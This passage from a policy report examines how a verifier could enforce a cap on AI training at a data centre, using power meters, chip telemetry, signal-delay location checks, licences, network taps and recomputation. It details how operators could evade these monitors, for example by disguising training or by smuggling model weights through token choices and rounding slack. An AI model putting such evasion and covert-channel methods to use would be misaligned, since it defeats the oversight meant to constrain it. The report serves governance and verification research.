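| That the chip was in use throughout, never idle from cold | 0.059 |

The second row and those below it depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, and nobody yet has a deployable way to observe that independently. Without knowing the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about 1. The third row also assumes that the hidden work resembles the two examples, but an operator could hide work that doesn't.

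Even the best case would be too imprecise to detect the diversion in the running example. If 0.059 held for every chip at the site, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equivalent to the output of 5,900 chips, almost six times the diversion. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their results extend from one chip to a whole site, where an operator could also choose how to spread the work. They took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, and a separate meter would add uncertainty.

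### The rhythm of a training run

A fast meter records how the load changes from moment to moment, as well as the total energy used. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls with them. Inference does not produce this regular pattern, because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

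The same three researchers tried to find that beat in simulated data (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). Their detector uses a technique that sonar operators developed to follow a drifting tone. It divides the power record into overlapping 16-second pieces, finds the strong frequencies in each, and looks for a peak that moves only slowly from one piece to the next. It allows for this movement because the beat of a real run drifts, for example when one overheated chip slows all the others. From five minutes of data, the detector found at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

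The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Hourly records, such as a utility might keep for billing, are useless for this purpose. A false-alarm rate of 1% per five minutes means about three false alarms a day at each meter, so the researchers combined the results over a day, which reduced the rate to about one false alarm per thousand days.

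They then tested eight kinds of disguise. Only one, which makes the work very irregular, hid training from the detector in most five-minute periods. Its most effective form hid training in 73% of these periods, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. With this disguise, a small test model also needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. If the same held for the diverted chips in the running example, their forbidden run would take 56 days instead of 29, giving the verifier more time to find it. The test model had only 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so the extra computation needed for a large model might be quite different.

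These results apply to a site that has switched most of its chips to training. In the simulation, the forbidden run used 90% of the power that went to AI. The background included four small training runs that used 1.25% each, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that these would not trigger it. A forbidden run on 1% of the chips would therefore look like part of the background. The remedy would be to install meters closer to the chips, perhaps one for each row of 1,000, where the same run could again be the dominant load. The site in the running example would need 100 such meters.

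Other sources can produce a similar periodic pattern. The researchers found a slow oscillation in the power of an A100 that came from the chip's own power controls, and large batches of inference may also be periodic. Batteries could smooth the load before it reached the meter, and an operator might have them for an innocent reason, since grid companies dislike sudden swings in demand. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. The larger uncertainty is that nobody has tested the detector on a real data centre. Measurements from such sites are proprietary, and the researchers devised the inference part of their simulation themselves.

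### Recognising work from a single chip's current

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. In each, the chip was running either one of 17 openly available language models or one of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier then sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. The most useful clue was a dip in current at the end of each training step, when the chip updates the model and is mostly waiting for memory.

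Gargiulo and Kulp used 680 further recordings to test four ways of disguising training as inference. They trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each disguise had been the one tested. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48–88% under the other. Adding a rule that looked for the dip itself raised that lower rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

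*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) covered more hardware. Its classifier read power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second on nine types of chip. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises. It also mistook 3.06% of the other work for training, which at the site in the running example would mean about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any time. The readings come from counters inside the chip, and an operator could falsify them unless the hardware prevented it.

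Both classifiers had to learn from examples of the forbidden activity, so they may miss a cheater whose activity doesn't resemble those examples.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that the verifier can build without examples of cheating. The operator declares the permitted work, the verifier records the chip's supply current while that work runs, and any departure from the recorded pattern sets off an alarm.

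Kimpson clamped a coil around the supply cable of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating answers. The other recordings covered undisguised training, training disguised in five ways, and tasks unrelated to AI. All the AI work used one small model with 168 million parameters.

The detector works in four steps.

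1. It divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each by 25 features, such as how strong the current is at different frequencies relative to the whole.
2. An algorithm called an isolation forest learns from windows of declared work alone. It gives each new window a score that rises with how unusual the window is.
3. A second set of recordings of declared work fixes the threshold, at a level that 95% of its windows stay below.
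4. An alarm starts when three out of five successive windows exceed the threshold. A new window begins every second, so this can happen within a few seconds.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training under each of the five disguises tested. Kimpson obtained those figures from recordings made while developing the method. A separate test day, which was closer to real monitoring, had 188 usable episodes in which training alternated with declared inference for between 5 seconds and 4 minutes at a time. The detector caught all 188. An alarm was already sounding when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The test day included only one of the five disguises. None of the five was designed to defeat this detector, and they did not include the disguise that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

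During 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day, the detector raised one false alarm.

### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds like a good record. If every chip at the site in the running example had its own sensor and the same alarm rate, the verifier would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour

or about three every second. No inspectorate could look into them one by one.

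This rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. If false alarms occur independently, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 350 hours to one in 1.6 hours (a 95% confidence interval), or between about 290 and 63,000 an hour for the whole site. The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm came during that time. It generated answers for only 28 minutes, without a false alarm, which Kimpson calculates is compatible with up to 6.3 alarms an hour. The test day included no declared prompt-reading. The false-alarm rate of a busy chip, which matters most at a commercial site, is therefore almost unknown.

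The verifier can filter out most random alarms by responding only when many chips are in alarm at once. If a false alarm lasts ten seconds, a rate of 11,400 an hour means about 32 chips are in alarm at any moment, and a rate of 63,000 an hour means about 175. A forbidden run on 1,000 chips would add roughly 1,000 simultaneous alarms, so a rule that ignored anything below 500 would exclude the random ones and still catch the run. The verifier can also use duration, because a false alarm soon ends, while the forbidden run would continue for 29 days unless the operator interrupted it and accepted a later finish.

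The same reasoning could save sensors. If the verifier fitted them to 500 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 diverted chips had a sensor would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

This only works if the operator can't tell which cables have a working sensor. About five of the diverted chips would have one, so the verifier would have to rely more on how long the alarms lasted than on how many there were.

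Requiring simultaneous alarms does not rule out false alarms that share a cause. If the operator installs new software or starts offering a different kind of model, thousands of chips may depart from their recorded pattern in the same minute. The detector can't distinguish this from cheating. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did harmless work unrelated to AI, because nobody had declared that work. It also flagged training runs that threw away all their results. An alarm shows that a chip is doing something undeclared, but the verifier needs other evidence to find out what.

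### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector depends entirely on the recordings of declared work, which the verifier makes while the operator controls the chip. Kimpson therefore tested what happens when the recordings are incomplete or corrupted.

Some mistakes are obvious. When the recordings included only answer generation, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A monitor like that is useless, but the verifier would soon notice and could make a better recording.

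Other mistakes suppress alarms. In one test, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings the detector learned from but kept it in those used to set the threshold. Idling then looked unusual, and the threshold rose so high to avoid alarms on it that the detector missed all 188 episodes of training. Like a working detector, it raised no alarms during declared work. Including training in the recordings had a similar effect, and a few per cent was enough to hide some kinds of training later. The absence of alarms is therefore not evidence of compliance until the verifier has shown that the monitor works.

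One way to show this is to run some known training and see whether the detector flags it. The faulty detector with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17% of openly conducted training, compared with 100% for the sound one, so a single trial would have exposed it. The trial is less conclusive if the recordings used to set the threshold were corrupted. When they included a little training, the detector still flagged over 99% of open training but completely missed a disguised run. The test therefore has to use training that resembles the declared work as closely as a cheat's would. Kimpson also recommends that the verifier watch the recordings being made and spread them over several days, because a detector based on four minutes from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

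A classifier that learns from examples of training can also misclassify permitted work of a kind missing from its examples. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers using Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applied them to the new data. The version designed to handle disguised training detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also classed every window of declared prompt-reading as training. The simpler version made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows but missed one of the three runs entirely.

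The reference would have to include every kind of work the site does. In Kimpson's test, the operator declared three activities of one small model on one chip. A commercial operator serves many models, changes them often and spreads each over many chips. Kimpson did not test how quickly the task of recording them all would grow.

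## Reports from the chip itself

A clamp on a supply cable can show that a chip is doing undeclared work, but not what that work is. AI chips constantly take far more detailed measurements of their own operation to help engineers find faults. If each chip sent these measurements to the verifier with an unforgeable signature, the verifier could monitor a whole site without fitting 100,000 sensors.

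### What the counters record

Software that collects such readings is already in use. According to Nvidia, its free Fleet Intelligence service runs a small program on each server that streams readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's page for the program lists power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors for each chip, along with the server's network activity. Customers use the service to find faulty or idle machines, but a verifier could use the same kinds of readings to help check compliance with a cap on computing power.

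| Reading | What it records | What it could indicate under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Share of the time in which the chip was working | The most operations it can have done, and whether "idle" chips were idle |
| Memory use | How full the memory is and how fast data moves through it | Whether the chip is training, which takes more memory than running the same model |
| Traffic between chips | Data sent over the links to other chips | How many chips are working on one job |
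| Energy | Total electricity used | Whether the other readings are plausible |

Utilisation in monitoring software is a looser measure than the share of top speed used in the calculations above, because a chip can be busy all day and still do only a fraction of the operations it could.

In the running example, even an exact count of operations would not expose the forbidden run, because each of the 1,000 diverted chips does 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days, the same as a neighbouring chip that serves customers at the same speed. The verifier also has to know which chips worked together, so the traffic readings matter as much as the totals.

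### How a chip signs its report

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could recognise training from readings like these, but an operator could falsify them. Attestation is meant to prevent that. A full version would work as follows.

1. At the factory, the chip receives a secret key that never leaves it. The manufacturer records the matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signature but not imitate it.
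2. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip combines this number with its identity, its readings and a description of its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), and signs the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature, which shows which chip sent the report and that nobody has altered it since. The random number shows that the report is not an old one sent again.
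5. The verifier compares the firmware with a list of approved versions and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's certificate.
6. The verifier compares the readings with the declared work, and the chip's identity with the registry.

The firmware check is essential because a chip running firmware that falsifies readings could still sign them with a valid signature. The check also makes the verifier dependent on the manufacturer. According to Intel, which offers a service for checking Nvidia chips, even a verifier that runs the check on its own machine gets the approved firmware values and the certificate status from Nvidia.

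The signature protects only what the chip has signed. In Fleet Intelligence, a program on the operator's server gathers the readings, so if the chip signed only its identity and firmware, the operator could still change the readings before sending them. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the service supports attestation only on the Blackwell generation and newer. The H100 belongs to the previous generation, Hopper, so if the chips in the running example were H100s, the service would provide readings but no signed reports. The service now also accepts some older chips, including the A100, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*.

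### When a chip stops reporting

An operator that diverts a chip is unlikely to leave its reporting software running, so the verifier would probably see the chip stop reporting. The verifier can notice this only if the registry lists the chips that should be reporting.

A chip can also stop reporting because of a power cut, a broken network card or a move to another site. In the earlier ledger, the operator scrapped 1,000 chips in a quarter, or about 11 a day. If 1,000 chips stopped reporting in a week, the loss would stand out, but the same loss spread over three months would look like ordinary wear. The verifier would therefore still need proof that each retired chip no longer works.

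The agreement should therefore set a deadline. For example, the operator might have one day to explain why a chip stopped reporting and a week to show the chip to the verifier, who would otherwise count it as missing. The 1,000 chips need 29 days for their run, so that would leave about three weeks to act. Nvidia's current service has no such consequences. Customers choose whether to install it, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia could not use it to switch off a chip that was found in China. A stricter system would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received permission to run.

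### Location from signal delay

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and t is the time for the round trip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

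300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. Light in glass fibre travels about a third more slowly, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. The verifier can rely on the smaller figure only if the signal stayed in fibre all the way, since a radio link would be faster.

The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delay. A cheater can add delay too, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip, or at least whoever holds its key, is nearby, but a slow reply proves very little because it could come from a nearby chip or a distant one.

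The researcher Erich Grunewald illustrated the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* with a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip responded to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it could not be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point. Transformer reports that the method has worked in demonstrations on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judges in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the method is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. IAPS also expects a version that needs only new software to be feasible and fairly cheap.

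Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, 32 km corresponds to a round trip of 0.3 milliseconds, so even a small variation in the chip's signing time would affect the estimate. A verifier could discover that the 1,000 chips in the running example had moved to another country, but not that they had moved to a warehouse across town. Nor would a location check reveal that the chips had trained a forbidden model or that a forbidden customer had rented them remotely, because they would still be in the correct place.

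Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers who compared five kinds of location check: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. The researchers found that only visits and geolocation by timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. That comparison was about smuggling, and the verifier of a cap would need visits anyway to find out what the chips were doing.

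### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's new rule

In December 2026 the United States was close to requiring location checks for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give exporters 180 days to add location verification to the chips and require them to report diversion or tampering (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*). By July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version of it (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott's approval as the last one needed to add them. Congress still had to pass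 the defence bill, so the Act was not yet law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that chips already transmit their temperature and power use, so adding location would take little technical change.

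How much the Act would help depends on which method companies choose. The draft that Newsroom America describes would allow inspections, statements by the company or timed signals, and Faisal mentions inventory monitoring as an alternative to location tracking. CSET found that inventory software was not secure enough, and a company's own statement is even weaker evidence if the company is the suspect.

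On 30 November Nvidia announced, on its own initiative, that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the service was monitoring more than 100,000 chips at the time. That is about one for every 200 chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not announced a starting date, a list of the chips covered or a penalty for operators that refuse. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location from signal delay as well as the server's readings.

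The Act and Nvidia's rule both concern chips abroad, so neither would give a foreign government information about data centres in the United States, where most AI computing power is. Nor does either apply to the chips that Huawei makes in China. They could still give a future verifier working software and experience with false alarms.

### Snapshots of a model in training

A model's weights can identify a forbidden training run, which a location check can't do. Weights, also called parameters, are the product of all the model's training so far. A large model's weights are spread over many chips, so each chip holds a fragment. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of having chips save these fragments as evidence.

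1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, the firmware pauses the chip and copies its fragment to the operator's own storage. The operator can't prepare by swapping in harmless weights because it doesn't know when the pause will come.
2. The chip computes a hash of the fragment, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would produce. It either keeps the hash in protected memory or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. In the latter case, it can't resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.
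3. For every training run, the operator keeps a transcript with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. An inspector examines randomly chosen chips and asks the operator for the transcript behind each hash.
5. The verifier tests whether that transcript really leads to those weights, and then whether the run it describes was allowed.

This fits a cap on training runs better than any count of operations, since one honest transcript gives the total FLOP of the whole run. The verifier can therefore use a single chip to expose all the others that took part. However, a snapshot taken before the run passes the limit shows only a run that is still legal. So Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches twice the limit, and suggests a lower threshold if the verifier wants to intervene earlier.

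Suppose the diverted chips in the running example continued to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take them about two months. In the second month, each has a 95% chance of saving at least one incriminating snapshot. To find one with 90% probability, the verifier has to examine

ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 240 chips

out of the 100,000 that month. Shavit assumes more cautiously that chips can run at full speed. About 390 chips could then do the same work, and the verifier would have to examine about 630.

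Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA employed, could catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million fast chips worldwide. The same assumptions give about 4,700 inspectors for Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower limit accounts for most of the increase, because a smaller run can use fewer chips and is harder to catch by random sampling.

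Shavit did not build the system and listed several unsolved problems. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, where different programs put them in different places. Pausing one chip can hold up thousands that are waiting for its results. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell that work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. At the site in the running example, exempting 1% of the chips would leave enough for the forbidden run.

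### Licences that run out

Other designs would stop a chip from working instead of collecting evidence about it. Under "offline licensing", a chip works only while it has an unexpired permit from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that might need only new firmware.

The licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. When the chip starts up, it checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the licence is for that chip and that the chip has not used it before. It then records the licence's serial number and counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops computing unless it finds another licence. The chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator, because the operator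 can request and load the files.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, that lasts 6.8 days. If the verifier noticed 1,000 chips were missing and issued no more licences, the chips could work for at most another 6.8 days, enough for about 23% of the 29-day run. This assumes the operator had not saved up licences. To prevent that, Petrie would require signed proof that a chip had used its old licences before it received more.

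Licences could enforce a cap on the number of chips held, because unregistered chips would not get licences. They would be much less useful against forbidden training at a declared site, because the chip counts time regardless of the work it does, and the regulator would keep renewing the licences of chips that seemed to be serving customers.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that existing chips could have the system within a year. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary protection against altered or outdated firmware. Nvidia set a partial precedent in 2021, when it used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. However, it has not adopted licensing for its AI chips. When Nvidia announced its monitoring service in December 2025, it said its chips contained no kill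 switches.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design adds a second processor to enforce whatever rules the parties agree on. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call this design a flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The second processor, called the "guarantee processor", sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. A sealed enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

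The guarantee processors in a cluster can exchange signed messages and add up their records. The total would reveal a large training run spread across diverted chips, even if each chip did only 10²¹ FLOP, which looks innocent on its own. The processors could certify that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure, the data or the model. They could also certify that no run on a given set of chips had ever passed the limit, or halt any run that did. To keep the rules current, each processor might have to install an update every three months or block its chip. An agreement could require several states to approve any change to the rules.

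Such a certificate would establish whether the chips it covers complied with a cap on training runs. It would be less conclusive for a cap on computing for a particular purpose, because the parties would first have to define a term like "capabilities research" in a way a processor can test. It would provide no evidence about 1,000 chips without a guarantee processor.

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but several technical problems remained. They expected early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the mechanism into new chips, retrofitting existing hardware, or starting with firmware and software changes. The sealed enclosure needs new hardware, so it would take longer to introduce than Petrie's licences.

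### Trusting a chip that the other side made or holds

Under all these designs, the verifier must trust a device that a suspect may control. Suppose China wants to check a data centre in the United States. An American company designed the chips and signed their firmware, and an American operator holds them. Together, the two could install firmware that skipped the logging and still produced valid signatures. Shavit raises this possibility but leaves it largely unresolved. The United States would have the same difficulty with Huawei chips in China. With Nvidia chips in China, it could trust the maker, but the operator would have physical control of the chips, and the Chinese government would worry about remote shut-off. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about this in 2025 (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

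Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole flexHEG design so that every party could examine what the device ought to do. They accept that the parties would also have to monitor the factories that make the devices to know that those delivered match the design.

All such protections are weaker when the owner holds the chip, because someone with enough time, skill and equipment can eventually tamper with it. Shavit argues that most physical attacks leave damage that an inspector could find on a sampled chip. Petrie adds that an attack that works on one chip in a laboratory may be too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands. Both arguments are stronger when a violation requires many chips, but under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a cheat would need to tamper successfully with only about 1,000, or fewer if it could wait longer.

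Partial protection is still useful for export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that chips verify their surroundings and shut down in forbidden places. It presents such features as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and does not expect perfect security. A low cap on training runs needs more complete protection, because one small group of chips outside the system can break the cap.

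Older chips are the most obvious example. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were already in use, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. New firmware could add licensing or location checks to some, but it can't put a secret key into a chip made without one. The parties could retire these chips, confine them to separate halls under closer inspection, or monitor them with devices outside the chip.

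## Network taps and recomputation

A verifier that can't trust the chips' own reports can monitor the site's network cables instead. In the running example, the forbidden run produces a model, which is of little use to the operator until it leaves the site or is used to answer questions. Either would add to the traffic on the cables. The verifier can record that traffic, pick a few computations from the record and rerun them to check that the operator described them honestly. This works with old chips and with chips that a rival made, because it doesn't depend on anything inside them.

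### From the cable to the comparison

Suppose the site in the running example may use only approved models to serve customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that could record the site's traffic. The procedure has five steps, including the checks that follow the recording.

1. **Tap.** The parties place a network tap on every link between the chips and the outside world, just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming requests.
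2. **Fingerprint.** The tap computes a hash of each batch of data and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator stores the data.
3. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and the operator has to produce the matching data.
4. **Recomputation.** A computer in a sealed facility takes the customer's request, the approved model and the original settings, and generates the answer again.
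5. **Comparison.** The verifier learns whether the new answer matches the recorded one.

The operator must commit to a record of all its traffic before it knows which part the verifier will check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds a precaution to the fourth step. The computer that repeats the work receives the request but not the recorded answer, so it can't pass the test by copying that answer.

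Neither party has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building. The device also overwrites the parts of each data packet where the operator could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one. When it needs random numbers for this, each party commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

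The operator of the site in the running example would have to store up to 3.5 million gigabytes of data a day. This assumes, as Cankaya and colleagues do, that a busy chip generates 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and that the packaging around each token takes about 200 bytes. They still consider storage a negligible part of a data centre's costs.

### How many false answers get through

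Suppose the verifier checks a random share *s* of the recorded answers, and a check always exposes a false one. The chance that *k* false answers all escape is

(1 − s)ᵏ

and the average number of false answers up to and including the first one caught is 1/s. If the verifier checks one answer in 1,000, a cheating operator can expect to give about 1,000 false ones before it is caught. It has a 37% chance of getting away with 1,000, a 5% chance with 3,000 and a 0.7% chance with 5,000.

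An operator can smuggle out little data in 1,000 false replies. Suppose it has trained a forbidden model and tries to send it out disguised as replies to customers. If each reply holds 4 kilobytes of text, 1,000 of them carry 4 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte (TB), which would need 250 million replies. The verifier would expect to catch one in 1,000 of these, or 250,000.

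The operator might instead invent replies to explain what the 1,000 diverted chips were doing. If each chip should have produced two replies a second, the operator needs 2,000 false ones every second. A verifier that checked one reply in a million would expect to find the first false reply after about eight minutes, and one that checked one in a billion would expect to find it about six days into the 29-day forbidden run.

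The number of checks the verifier needs does not depend on the size of the site. If it checks 300 random answers and all of them match, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are false. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.1% are false, it needs about 3,000 checks, all of which must match.

These figures apply only to work that the operator has recorded. If the operator reports the diverted chips as idle, every recorded answer will match and sampling will not reveal the diversion. The verifier then has to rely on power readings or on taps inside the site. Cankaya and colleagues say that a tap at the boundary makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out, but does not prevent the work itself.

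### Why an honest answer may not match

Running the same model twice on the same request can give different answers, for two reasons. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. Computers also round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of other requests the chip is handling.

The first problem is easily solved if the operator records the seed, the starting number that determines the random choices, because the verifier can then repeat them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed this check to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out of a company by hiding them in the model's answers. Someone who knows the seed can tell that the model is extremely unlikely to have produced a stretch of smuggled data as a reply.

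Rounding is harder to deal with. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the operator can hide information in its choice among the answers that would pass. From the work of Rinberg and colleagues, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. At the site in the running example, that would be

100,000 chips × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bits = 20 million bits a second

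which is enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than five days. The estimate assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the operator controls every answer, so it is a worst case. It is nonetheless by far the largest leak left in the design. By comparison, an operator that hid messages in faked hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day from a site twice as large.

The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable, so that the verifier does not have to allow for any differences in the results. The operator would have to log the software version, how the chips were arranged and which requests each chip handled together. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives repeatable results on a large model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

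### Whose computer repeats the work

If the verifier supplies the computer, it knows which program the computer runs and can compare the model and software with an approved list. But that computer would handle the operator's secrets and its customers' messages, and many operators would refuse to allow this.

If the operator supplies the program used for recomputation, it can keep its secrets, but the verifier learns much less. The verifier can confirm only that some program turns the recorded input into the recorded output. That program might be part of a training run, which is just as repeatable as an answer to a customer.

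Researchers are working on a way around this, called compartmentalisation, which would limit the data that goes into each computation and the number of operations it uses. An approved model can answer a million-token request from about 2 MB of new input. Repeating one training step for a model with more than a trillion parameters also requires the current state of the training, which is about 10 to 20 TB. That is at least five million times as much, so a limit on input could exclude large training runs without anyone reading the program. The idea is new, and it is not yet clear how well it will work.

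### Slower links between racks

Some measures make forbidden training impractical instead of trying to detect it. The chips in a data centre stand in racks, and the updates in a large training run have to pass between many of them. Inference needs far less traffic between racks. By one rough estimate, a rack that serves customers sends and receives only a few megabytes a second, mostly text. The parties could therefore unplug the fast network that connects the racks and limit each rack's remaining link to, say, 10 megabytes a second (MB/s). An update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would then take

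10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes a second = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours.

Ordinary training would be impractical at that speed, but some methods compress the updates and send them less often. A rough calculation for a trillion-parameter model, based on results from a much smaller one, suggests that these methods could reduce the slowdown to about tenfold. Nobody knows whether they work across the thousands of racks in a large data centre. A tenfold slowdown would lengthen the forbidden run in the running example from 29 days to about 290, though smaller models would slow down less because their updates are smaller.

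The limit also has no effect within a rack. A rack of 72 chips, each equal to 2.5 H100s, supplies 180 H100-equivalents and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 160 days without sending updates to another rack. It would need more than 400 years to reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Bandwidth limits therefore support a high cap much more strongly than a low one.

The slowdown the verifier needs depends on how many chips it has failed to find. The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's computing power would escape monitoring. In that case, slowing training on monitored chips more than 1,000-fold would achieve little, because the hidden chips would then be the bigger problem.

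### Proven memory wipes

A training run that stays within one rack has to keep its progress there for months. If the verifier could make the operator regularly erase each rack and reload only approved models, that progress would be lost. The operator might try to copy it elsewhere first, but copying a 10 TB training state at 10 MB/s would take more than 11 days.

The verifier needs proof that the rack's memory is empty. It can fill the memory with random data and then request the values at randomly chosen positions, with a deadline for each reply. An operator that had kept something else in the memory would not have room for all the random data and would fail some of the requests. Fetching the missing values from another machine would take measurably longer.

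The engineering company Amodo Design has tried this. Its wipe took about 24 hours for a rack, so a daily wipe would leave no working time. It also left more than 100 TB unwiped, enough to hold several copies of a large training run. Most of the trouble came from the solid-state drives, which are slow to fill and contain spare storage that ordinary software can't reach. If the operator kept all drives outside the racks, wiping the remaining memory might take about 43 minutes, and a daily wipe would then take up 3% of the rack's working time.

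### Zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputation exposes the operator's data to another computer, even if no person sees it. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing that a stated computation gives a stated result without revealing its secret inputs. The operator could prove that an approved model wrote a certain reply while keeping the model's weights secret.

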